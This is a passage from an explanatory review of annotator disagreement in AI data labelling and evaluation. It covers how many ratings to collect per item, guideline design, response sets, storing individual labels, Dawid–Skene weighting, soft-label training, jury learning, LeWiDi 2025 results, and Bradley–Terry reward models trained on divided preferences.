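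This explains much of the apparent conflict in the research. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also supported covering a broad set of items. In three datasets of emotional speech and dialogue, the second extra label on an item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first.

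By contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) found that even 5 to 10 responses per item were too few for many common ways of comparing models. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that 1,000 ratings in total could be enough for at least one performance measure on every dataset tested, but this nearly always required more than 10 raters per item.

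Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that the number of ratings needed, and the best number of raters per item, depend on the measure. They simulated two models, made one worse by randomly altering 30% of its responses, and tested how many ratings it took to tell them apart. In one of their datasets, DICES, 123 people all rated the same 350 conversations for safety. On this dataset, a measure that compared the full spread of answers needed 1,000 ratings and worked best with 100 raters on each of 10 conversations. Accuracy against the most common label needed 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters per conversation. On a dataset of toxic comments, accuracy worked best with a single rating per comment.

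Ten conversations may be enough to distinguish those two simulated models, but they can't represent everything users ask about. A team that wants to find out where a model fails would still need many more.

The number of raters matters as well as the number of ratings. Someone who is strict about one comment will probably be strict about the next, so 100 ratings from 5 people carry less information than 100 ratings from 100 people. When the simulation accounted for the same people rating whole batches of toxic comments, the number of ratings needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

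Kohli's *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* found that, when training on soft labels, about 10 annotators per item were enough to get most of the possible improvement in matching how people's answers divided. Teaching a model to recognise which items cause disagreement took 20 to 50 annotators per item.

Few teams can afford that for every item. *Who and What?* (2026) supports perspectivism but warns that requiring many labels could shut out poorly funded research groups, and suggests concentrating on the kinds of items where annotators' characteristics are likely to matter. A team could also start with three ratings per item and buy more for items where the raters disagree. Three raters will all agree on 37% of items that divide the population 70 to 30, so the team should also collect extra ratings on a random sample of the unanimous items.

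### What the guidelines ask for

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive guidelines, under which annotators apply a given rule, from descriptive guidelines, under which they give their own views. For the blood-pressure reply, annotators following a prescriptive guideline would judge whether it suggests giving someone medicine without their knowledge, while those following a descriptive one would say whether they personally find the advice acceptable.

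Prescriptive guidelines suit a company with a settled content policy, while descriptive guidelines suit a researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful. Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach better in general, but they argue that a team should choose one. If the team leaves the choice to the annotators, some will apply what they take to be the rule and others will give their opinions, and nobody will be able to tell the two kinds of label apart.

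The choice also determines how to interpret disagreement. Under prescriptive guidelines, disagreement shows that an annotator misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear, and the team should fix the problem. Under descriptive guidelines, disagreement may be what the team wanted to learn about, unless carelessness caused it.

Röttger and colleagues tested the contrast by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20. All 60 labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

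| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The prescriptive question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Chance-corrected agreement in the descriptive group is low because one answer was much more common than the other. If each annotator gives the more common answer about 80% of the time, two annotators will agree on about 68% of posts by chance.

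The control group agreed no more than the people who gave their personal views, and the posts that divided one group were not systematically different from those that divided the other. Asking people to apply "the criteria" evidently achieves little unless the team spells them out. The prescriptive group, like the coders who applied the tight definitions of television violence, showed that people can agree on how to apply a rule, but not that the rule is good.

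Writing good rules is hard. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages, and annotators must still use their own judgment where rules have gaps. An advantage of written rules is that outsiders can read them and object. Descriptive annotation doesn't need these rules, but it requires far more annotators to represent a population. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of toxicity that collected labels from 641 annotators, but on only 15 examples.

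Small changes to a question can also change annotators' answers. Fleisig and colleagues describe research in which annotators were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. A developer building a system that will penalise people should therefore ask annotators whether a rule was broken, since a model trained only on labels for the features could be harsher than the annotators. Over two-thirds of Mechanical Turk workers in one survey also thought that knowing the purpose of a confusing task would help them.

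### Which answers the form allows

Many forms use forced choice, where the annotator must pick exactly one option. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) contrast this with asking for a response set, meaning all the options the annotator considers reasonable.

Suppose a parent asks an AI whether to take a six-year-old to her grandmother's funeral. Reply A recommends taking her, and reply B recommends leaving her with a friend. In one town, everyone considers both replies reasonable, and when they have to choose, half pick A and half pick B. In another town, half the people accept only A, because they think it is wrong to keep a child away from a family funeral. The other half accept only B, because they think a funeral is no place for a child.

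| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A when forced to pick one | 50% | 50% |
| Consider A reasonable | 100% | 50% |
| Consider B reasonable | 100% | 50% |

A developer who sees only the forced choices can't distinguish the first town, where either reply would satisfy everyone, from the second, where each reply would seem like bad advice to half the people.

More annotators would not solve the problem. The share of people who choose A is:

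share choosing A = a + f × b

The share who pick A is a + b × f, where a is the share who accept only A, b is the share who accept both replies, and f is the chance that someone who accepts both will pick A. This is 0 + 0.5 × 1 in the first town and 0.5 + 0 × f in the second, and many other combinations also give 50%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if annotators make no mistakes, forced choices reveal the response sets only when the form has a separate option for each possible set. They also show that forced choice can lead a team to select a worse LLM judge.

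The simplest remedy is to add a "both are reasonable" option and tell annotators to use it whenever it applies. This should be separate from the "unsure" option that Fleisig and colleagues recommend, since a person can be sure that two replies are both fine. Forced choice is still useful because people who accept both replies may prefer one. A team that needs to know both acceptability and preference can ask annotators which replies they would accept and then which one they prefer.

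Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tried annotation without forced choice in Malaysia. They took topics from Malaysian online discussions and used AI models to write prompts and three replies to each. The final dataset has 107 prompts, each rated by three of the 20 Malaysian participants. Raters marked every reply as acceptable or unacceptable, with a short reason, and could accept all three or none.

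On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more replies each had the support of at least two of the three raters. Keeping only the most popular reply would have discarded the others. For example, on a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted a reply with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principles against career obligations.

Chua and colleagues illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. If a dataset keeps only "1957", a model may learn to treat "1963" as a worse answer, though it is the date that matters to some Malaysians. This case is easier than most because the question is ambiguous and a good reply can explain both dates.

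The 79% figure is weak evidence that the raters had different cultural perspectives. They accepted 625 of the 963 replies they rated, or 65%. If each rater had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one reply with majority support. Similarly, 21% of prompts had at least two replies that all three raters accepted, close to the roughly 18% expected by chance. The study does show that the raters found most of the replies acceptable, which forced choice would have hidden.

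Some features of the study may also have encouraged people to accept more replies. The instructions said there was no single correct answer. Chua and colleagues meant one of the three replies to agree, one to disagree and one to take a balanced position, but on sensitive prompts the AI models sometimes gave similar, cautious answers, and accepting two replies that make the same point is not a sign of pluralism.

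The sample is too small to support conclusions about Malaysia, and Chua and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Only two participants were Indian and only one was over 64. With three raters per prompt, one person can decide whether a reply has majority support. Chua and colleagues suggest that 79% is probably an underestimate, because people from outside the relevant region or ethnic group judged some of the prompts. But outsiders might just as easily accept a reply that people from that region or group would reject.

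### What to store

Dataset builders often discard individual labels before publication. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) found 103 datasets on argument quality, of which only 24 included individual annotators' labels. Jha tried to compare annotator pools in four datasets but could use only two, because no two people had rated the same item in PRISM and HelpSteer2 included only combined scores. HelpSteer2's makers have since released the individual ratings.

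Each label should come with a code for its annotator that stays the same across items. Without one, nobody can tell whether the same three people dissented every time. It also helps to record the annotator's reasons, the wording of the question and the item's batch. For prescriptive tasks, *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends recording which guideline each label rests on. If a company later changes its rule on secret medication, it can find the labels that depended on the old rule and leave the rest unchanged.

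The more a dataset contains about each person, the easier it is to identify them. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that the risk is usually low if the annotators' codes are random, since clinical annotators are mostly professionals who have consented. This argument is convincing for radiologists reading scans, whose labels reveal little about their private lives, but less so for people giving their views on religion and ethnic politics. Chua and colleagues published only totals for their participants' backgrounds, which included one Kayan person and one person who works in wildlife conservation. If they had published each person's background next to their ratings, an acquaintance of either participant could have looked up that participant's opinions.

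Contributing only a few labels may not do much to protect an annotator's privacy. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found no significant link between how many labels a person had contributed and how well the algorithms predicted their answers. The algorithms did better on people who agreed with other annotators. Unusual annotators may therefore be harder to predict, but their pattern of answers could help to identify them. They are also the people whose views perspectivists most want to preserve.

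Asking less intrusive questions can reduce the risk. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicted ratings from demographic information and a survey about people's online preferences, without linking ratings from the same person. The survey answers substituted well for extensive demographic questions. However, a team that doesn't link ratings can't check whether someone is consistent.

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) recommends that dataset builders publish each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, and add demographic information only when they can do so responsibly. For a sensitive topic, they could identify each annotator by a random code and a broad age band, and keep more detailed backgrounds in a separate file open only to approved researchers.

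## Combining labels into one answer or keeping them apart

Majority voting works well when annotators are usually right and make their mistakes independently. Suppose there are two possible labels and each annotator picks the correct one 70% of the time. In a group of three, all three are right 34% of the time and exactly two are right 44% of the time, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With five annotators, the majority is right 84% of the time.

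If each annotator is right only 40% of the time, as could happen with a trick question, a majority vote of three annotators is right 35% of the time. Counting votes also gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

The best-known way to weight annotators comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records, where observers make errors and nobody may know the true answer. Their algorithm estimates the true answers and the observers' error rates together:

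1. Guess each item's label, usually from the share of votes for each option.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate how often each annotator gives each answer when a given label is true.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item, so that reliable annotators count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the algorithm has estimated that one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first calls a comment toxic and the other two call it harmless. If both labels are equally common, the first vote multiplies the odds that the comment is toxic by 9, and each of the other votes divides them by 1.5. The resulting odds are 4 to 1 that the comment is toxic, so the algorithm labels it toxic even though most of the annotators called it harmless.

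The algorithm also adjusts for each annotator's habits. If a strict annotator marks 95% of toxic comments as toxic but also 40% of harmless ones, their "toxic" vote raises the odds that a comment is toxic by a factor of only 2.4, while their "harmless" vote lowers those odds by a factor of 12.

This is a clear improvement on counting votes when a task has one right answer, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. But models of this kind assume that each item has a single hidden label, so they attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators, as Xu and Jurgens point out.

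### Two consistent readings

Suppose ten annotators judge 100 AI replies to people who care for elderly relatives, and none of the annotators makes a mistake. Seven think it can be acceptable to deceive a relative for the relative's own good, and three think it never is. All ten agree about 80 of the replies. The other 20 recommend some deception, and the annotators split seven to three on every one.

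A simple version of the algorithm gives each annotator a single accuracy score. It starts from the vote shares, so it first gives each contested reply a 70% chance of being acceptable. From this it estimates an accuracy of 94% for the seven annotators who accepted the contested replies and 86% for the three who rejected them. The odds then become about a million to one in favor of a contested reply being acceptable.

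On the next pass, the three score about 80% and the seven score almost 100%. Perfect accuracy would make the odds infinite, so suppose the software caps it at 98%. The log-odds that a contested reply is acceptable are then:

7 × ln(0.98 / 0.02) − 3 × ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 27.2 − 4.2 ≈ 23

The algorithm has turned a 70/30 split into odds of about ten billion to one.

The algorithm's weighting can also change the label. If only five of the ten annotators rate a reply, and all three dissenters are among them, a majority vote would record "unacceptable". The algorithm would instead put the odds at about 37 to 1 for "acceptable", because it gives the other two annotators more weight. A team that rehired annotators based on their accuracy scores would lose the only ones who object to deception.

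The calculation goes wrong because it treats the seven's labels as independent evidence when all seven are applying the same principle. A sign of this is how often the three dissenters agree with each other. If they were making independent mistakes 20% of the time, all three would be wrong about the same reply less than once in 100 replies, but they dissent together on 20 in every 100. However, the labels would look the same if the task were to apply a company policy and the three had misunderstood it, in which case they would deserve their score of 80%.

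One remedy is to let each group of annotators have its own right answer. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) adapts MACE, a relative of Dawid–Skene that estimates how often each annotator answers without regard to the true label. NUTMEG assumes that each group has one true label per item, and that its members give that label whenever they try to.

The test of NUTMEG used simulated data with 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in another, and five labels for each of 500 items. Majority voting, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two other standard methods recovered the larger group's labels, but they did worse on the smaller group's labels as the groups disagreed more often. NUTMEG recovered both sets, though it was less accurate for the smaller group. With only five labels per item, about a third of items would have no annotator from that group.

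In a second simulation, the groups disagreed on 20% of items. NUTMEG needed five labels per item to recover 92% of the minority's answers when the minority made up 30% of annotators, and more than 15 when it made up 10%. Copying the majority's answers would already have recovered 80% of the minority's answers.

The simulations favour NUTMEG because Ivey and colleagues generated the data under NUTMEG's assumption that each group has one true answer. They also tested it on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness by training models on the processed labels and measuring how well the models predicted the spread of each group's answers. On politeness, NUTMEG did best, and even majority voting often did better than training on all the raw labels. On offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. The politeness result should worry perspectivists, because it suggests that raw labels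 can contain enough error to make a model worse at predicting people's opinions.

### Training on the split itself

Soft-label training uses the annotators' vote shares as the target. A classifier gives each option a probability, and training adjusts the classifier to reduce a loss, usually cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ p(c) × ln q(c)

The model gives option c probability q(c), and p(c) is the target. With a gold label, p(c) is 1 for the recorded answer and 0 for every other option. With a soft label, p(c) is the share of votes for option c. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* notes that switching from one to the other takes a single line of code.

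The table shows the loss on an item where annotators split 70/30.

| Model's probability for the more popular answer | Loss with a gold label | Loss with a soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.39 |

The gold label rewards ever greater confidence, while the soft-label loss is lowest when the model predicts the actual split.

Training on one vote at a time can have much the same effect as training on soft labels. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares soft labels with a method that randomly picks one annotator's vote for each item on every pass through the data. On average, both methods optimise the same objective. A team that keeps all the votes in its training file, but doesn't give the model the annotators' identities, is therefore already doing a form of soft-label training.

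*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that collapsing annotations forces models to express false confidence on ambiguous items. This is broadly right, but the effect is usually milder than the table suggests, because a model learns from many similar items. If each item has three annotators from a population that divides 70/30, the majority will favour the more popular answer on 78% of items, and a well-fitted model will learn to give that answer a probability of about 78%. With five annotators per item, both figures rise to about 84%. Majority voting has the same accuracy when there is a correct answer and each annotator has a 70% chance of choosing it. Adding annotators therefore makes the majority label more accurate when a correct answer exists, but moves the model's predictions further from the real split when there isn't one.

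Soft labels can also make a model more accurate. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), image classifiers trained on soft labels were 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points more accurate on ambiguous images than classifiers trained on the same annotators' majority labels. The vote shares presumably helped by showing which other class an image resembled.

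*What Majority Labels Hide* studied 6,731 YouTube comments, each labelled for sexism by three native speakers of the relevant Arabic dialect. Soft-label training improved the match between the models and the annotators on contested comments but worsened it on unanimous ones. The models also couldn't reliably identify which comments were contested. A model with that weakness is likely to express some doubt about clear cases as well as contested ones.

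A distributional reward model applies a similar idea to scores for AI replies, by predicting how they vary across people.

### Choosing a measure

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on how they score it. Accuracy measures only whether the model's most likely answer matches the majority label. Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares of annotators who chose each label. The table compares four predictions for an item on which annotators split 70/30.

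| Prediction | Matches the majority label | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | Yes | 0 |
| 90/10 | Yes | 0.4 |
| 100/0 | Yes | 0.6 |
| 45/55 | No | 0.5 |

The first two predictions are equally accurate, but only the first matches how the annotators split. The two measures rank the last two predictions in opposite orders, since 100/0 is better by accuracy and 45/55 is closer to the real split. Accuracy is more relevant if a system must either remove or keep each comment and the majority is entitled to decide. Manhattan distance is more useful if a moderator wants to know which comments will divide people.

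Combining labels rather than keeping them apart can change who wins a competition. *What Majority Labels Hide* describes a 2023 contest in detecting sexist tweets, where the team ranked first on majority labels came 14th to 16th when the organisers scored entries against the spread of labels.

Manhattan distance is less suitable for rating scales because it ignores how far apart two ratings are. If everyone rates a reply 5 out of 6 for sarcasm, a model that predicts all 4s and a model that predicts all 1s both have a Manhattan distance of 2. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the predicted votes would have to move along the scale, so it gives these models distances of 1 and 4.

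Cross-entropy is useful for training but awkward as a score. A perfect prediction scores 0.61 on an item with a 70/30 split and 0 on a unanimous item, so a perfect model would look worse on a dataset with more disagreement.

### Predicting each annotator

A soft label shows how many people dissented, but not whether the same people dissented each time. Predicting each annotator separately preserves that information.

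In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) gave a model one output per annotator, with all the outputs sharing the part of the network that processes the text. Training on a label from annotator 12 adjusts the shared part and annotator 12's output, but not the other outputs. A developer can examine the outputs separately, combine them, or use their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

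Davani and colleagues report that this approach performed as well as training on majority labels, or better.

Separate outputs become impractical when a dataset has thousands of annotators. An annotator embedding instead represents each person as a short list of numbers, which the model learns from that person's labels. A single function then predicts each person's answer from their numbers and the text. People who label alike end up with similar numbers, so the model can use one person's labels to help predict another's.

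A third option needs no training on individual annotators. A developer can put some of a person's past labels into a language model's prompt and ask the model how that person would label a new item.

### Choosing a jury

Once a model can predict individual annotators, somebody still has to decide whose predicted answers count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make this an explicit choice. A developer fills the seats of a jury, perhaps twelve, by specifying who should sit in each, such as a woman, a conservative or a particular annotator. The system then works as follows:

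1. It picks annotators from the dataset at random to fill the seats.
2. It predicts how each of them would rate the new comment.
3. It averages their predicted ratings.
4. It repeats this with many juries that fit the same description, and reports the median result.

It also shows how often juries of the same type would have decided differently and finds the smallest change in membership that would reverse the decision.

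Suppose 30% of one group and 70% of another would call a comment toxic. If the first group supplies 80% of the annotators, only 38% of all annotators will call it toxic, and a majority vote will label it not toxic. A jury with three seats for the first group and nine for the second would be expected to vote 60% toxic. Majority voting also weights the groups, but the weights depend on who happened to sign up for the annotation work.

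Gordon and colleagues trained their system on 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. The system combined embeddings of the comment, the annotator and the groups the annotator belonged to. When they asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, the share of non-white people on the juries was 2.9 times their share in the dataset. Using these juries changed 14% of classifications. The choice of jury therefore matters, but this result doesn't show that the new decisions were better.

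On a scale from 0 to 4, jury learning's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. The standard classifier was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it predicts the same rating for everybody. But jury learning also predicted the average rating of each comment better, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41. Predicting individual ratings can therefore be worthwhile even for a developer who wants a single score.

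### Results from LeWiDi 2025

The Learning with Disagreements competition (LeWiDi) tests methods on the same datasets. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. Teams could predict the spread of labels for each item, the label each annotator gave, or both.

The table shows the results for individual annotators. The baseline always guesses the most common label. For the two rating scales, the error is the average distance from the annotator's rating, as a fraction of the scale. For the other two tasks, it is the share of wrong answers.

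| Task | Annotators | Average labels per annotator | Baseline error | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, six-point scale | 872 | 37 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Irony, yes or no | 506 | 186 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, eleven-point scale | 4 | 500 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 483 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

The systems did far better than guessing on the two small datasets, where the same four people had labelled every item and explained their answers. They did much worse on irony, where the best system was wrong 28.9% of the time and no other team's system was significantly better than the baseline.

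Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators made irony judgments hard to predict. The sarcasm dataset is evidence against this, because it had more annotators and far fewer labels from each, yet the best system cut the error by about a third. The two measures aren't fully comparable, since a near miss on a six-point scale counts as only a small error. Still, people's judgments of irony may be harder to predict from their other judgments.

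*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that often failed to predict disagreement among annotators when a case looked straightforward. In one such case, a post reminisced about the days when people could live on a few small coins, and somebody replied, "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators considered the reply ironic, but the model tended to predict that everyone would agree about cases like this. It was better at imitating annotators' stable habits. For example, one annotator used 0 on the eleven-point scale much more often than the others, and the model did the same when predicting that person's ratings.

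The overall winner, Opt-ICL, also used a language model. Its developers trained it first on more than 40 datasets with a lot of disagreement, then on each competition dataset, and filled each prompt with as many of the annotator's past labels as possible. The three highest-ranked systems all predicted the spread of labels by predicting each annotator's label and adding up the results. This seems to be a good way to predict a group's labels, though these systems differed from the others in too many ways to be sure that it explains their ranking.

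On irony, Opt-ICL's predicted split had a Manhattan distance of 0.42, compared with 0.52 for a baseline that predicted the same split for every item. With two options, 0.42 means the predicted share was wrong by 21 percentage points on average. Much of this error may be unavoidable, because only about five people rated each item. If a reply divides the population 70/30, the share among five raters will differ from 70% by about 17 points on average. Even a model that predicted the true split exactly would then have an average distance of about 0.35.

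### The HateXplain comparison

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compares three ways of training the same language model, BERT, on HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. One model learned from majority labels, another from soft labels, and the third had a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. The third model's single answer was the average of these outputs.

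In the table, accuracy means agreement with the majority label. The last column shows how confident each model was when it gave the wrong answer on posts that annotators split between "hateful" and "offensive".

| Trained on | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on split posts | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
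| Each annotator's labels | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that none of the training methods can recover what majority voting discards, and that the problem has to be solved earlier, in the design of the annotation task. Their accuracy figures don't establish this, because they measure every model's agreement with the majority vote, so a model would score lower for correctly predicting a minority's view.

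A gap between unanimous and split posts would also appear with an ideal model. Suppose a share p of the population holds the more popular of two views about a post. If three annotators split two to one, the chance that the two hold the more popular view is:

p²(1 − p) / [p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)²] = p

If every post divided the population 65/35 and had three annotators, a model that always gave the more popular answer would match the majority label on 86% of unanimous posts but only 65% of split ones. This gap of more than 20 points is about as large as the one Muhumuza and colleagues found, even though the posts would all be equally divisive and no model could do better. HateXplain's posts do vary in how divisive they are, so this shows only that the gap they found could largely result from having three annotators per post.

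The third model's accuracy fell to 24.5% on split posts that the majority called offensive, compared with about 46% for the other two models. The scoring alone can't explain a drop this large. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the outputs recombines the views they had kept apart, so the experiment doesn't test whether the individual predictions were good.

The difference in confidence is the best evidence for keeping labels apart. A moderation system that is 71% confident when it mislabels disputed posts is less likely to send them to a human than one that is 50% confident. The evidence would be stronger if the study also showed that the third model stayed confident when it was right, because averaging 106 different outputs could make a model less confident about everything.

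### Too few labels per person

A common objection to modelling individual annotators is that most of them supply too few labels. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict individual labels in three datasets of offensive or hateful posts. In one dataset, 7,912 annotators had supplied fewer than 20 labels each on average. The model learned only one of their answers with confidence for more than 75% of the posts on which they disagreed, and more than one for about 12%. Anand and colleagues attribute this result to the small number of labels per person. But this dataset also had three possible labels, while the other two datasets had two, and a third label makes it harder for a model to give several answers a probability above 50%.

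*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* provides broader evidence from 46 datasets. It measured the squared error of models' predictions for each annotator, scaled to the range of possible ratings. The error was only 0.001 higher (95% confidence interval −0.001 to 0.003) for annotators whose share of unlabelled items was one standard deviation above their dataset's average. It was 0.025 higher for annotators who disagreed with others one standard deviation more than average. On a 100-point scale, that adds 250 to the squared error.

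The study suggests that a team with a reasonably large dataset needn't exclude people who contributed only a few labels. It doesn't show that the number of labels is unimportant, because the algorithms could use what they learned from prolific annotators to predict the labels of people who had labelled little. If everyone had labelled little, the algorithms would have had less to learn from. The study also didn't test the effect of removing labels.

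Methods that share information between annotators also seem to cope with sparse data. Most of the annotators in Gordon and colleagues' dataset had rated about 20 comments each. Ignatev and colleagues used ten past labels per person and reduced the error on sarcasm from 0.239 to 0.172. The objection is therefore stronger against giving every annotator a separate output than against using embeddings or prompts.

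A more serious problem is that dissenters are hard to predict. Some may disagree because they answer carelessly, and no algorithm should be able to predict their answers well. Others may have a consistent but unusual view. The study can't show how much of the extra error comes from each group. It recommends that dataset builders who want accurate models consider writing guidelines that increase agreement. That makes sense when there is a rule to apply, but on a question of values, such guidelines would make people easier to predict by removing the differences the model was supposed to learn.

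### Predicting people from their demographics

Jury learning and NUTMEG can both use demographic groups, which raises the objection that they stereotype people. Xu and Jurgens warn of the ecological fallacy, which here means inferring an individual's judgment from the average of their group. Even if women on average rate a type of comment as more toxic than men do, many women will rate it no more toxic than the average man does.

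NUTMEG is vulnerable to this objection because it assumes that everyone in a group would give the same answer if they were trying. Ivey and colleagues call this a simplification, and they think NUTMEG made no significant difference on offensiveness because people's judgments didn't vary systematically by group.

Gordon and colleagues reply that jury learning models individuals. A seat reserved for a woman goes to a particular woman in the dataset, and the model learns how her ratings differ from those of other women. The interface also shows where she falls within the range of women's ratings. This is a good answer when the model has plenty of her ratings. If it has only a few, it will probably have to rely more on her group, which makes stereotyping more likely.

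A person's earlier labels also seem to be more informative than their demographics. In LeWiDi 2025, Opt-ICL's developers found that showing the model these labels brought large gains, while demographic information made a negligible difference. Demographics can still help, since another team found that adding nationality and ethnicity improved its smaller model. But a developer who has a person's earlier labels has little reason to start with their age or gender.

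*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how much they agree with each other rather than by demographics. This avoids assumptions about what women or older people think, but the clusters may be hard to interpret, and a cluster of careless annotators could be mistaken for people who share a real point of view.

Someone might still want women on a jury that judges harassment of women, even if gender doesn't predict the ratings, because the decisions affect women. But a predicted vote is a poor substitute for consulting a person, because the annotator whose vote is predicted has never seen the comment and can't object to the prediction. Models also predict dissenters' votes least accurately. A moderator could use predicted juries to find comments that different groups are likely to disagree about, then ask real people from those groups to decide.

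## Training reward models on divided preferences

A reward model gives each reply a single score, but annotators usually choose the better of two replies, so the developer needs a method for turning choices into scores. This method determines how much influence outvoted annotators have.

### What a 60/40 split teaches

Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assumes that the chance of someone preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

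P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Two replies with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward reply a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, the formula assumes that a reply's appeal to a person is its reward plus random noise, and that the person picks the reply that appeals more. The model therefore treats all disagreement as noise, which it assumes has the same Gumbel distribution for every reply.

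Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A and the developer trains on every label. If d is the gap between the rewards, the average loss is:

loss = −0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts 60%. That requires a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

If the developer takes a majority vote first, the 40% disappear and the loss becomes −ln σ(d). *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) points out that no finite gap d minimizes this loss. Training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it, such as a penalty on large rewards or the end of the training run. As expected, Fang and colleagues found in real data that models trained on vote shares produced smaller gaps than models trained on majority labels.

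Similar pairs can also limit the reward gap, just as similar items limit a classifier's confidence. With three annotators per pair, the gap will settle near 0.61, which is still about 50% larger than the gap that matches people's preferences.

The rewards have no absolute meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that comparisons supervise only differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every reply to one prompt would not change any of the predictions.

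### Three replies and two winners

With only two replies, majority labels and individual labels lead to the same winner. With three, they may not.

Suppose a user wants a few lines for a retiring colleague's card. Reply A is a teasing joke, reply B is a warm note and reply C is a formal one. 60% of the annotators rank them A, B, C. The other 40% dislike teasing and rank them B, C, A. The developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair of replies.

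| Comparison | Share preferring the first reply | Majority label | Share predicted after training on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | A | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | A | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | B | 82% |

The majority labels rank A first, because it wins both of its comparisons, but a reward model trained on all the labels ranks B first. Its best-fitting rewards are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, so it predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although only 40% do.

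The model can't match all three shares, because the rewards for three replies have only two independent gaps between them. The loss is lowest when each reply's total of predicted wins equals its total of actual wins. A reply with a higher reward always has more predicted wins, so the rewards must rank the replies by their actual win rates. A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% (the average of 40% against A and 100% against C) and C wins 20%. This average win rate is called the Borda count, after a voting rule that ranks candidates this way. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) gives a short proof, and warns that the result may not hold if some pairs are compared more often than others.

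There is a good case for B, which everyone ranks first or second, but B wins only because it does so well against C. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that the winner can depend on which replies the developer samples, even with unlimited data. In this example, if A and B are equally common, A takes first place once C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled replies, even though nobody's opinion of the joke or the warm note has changed.

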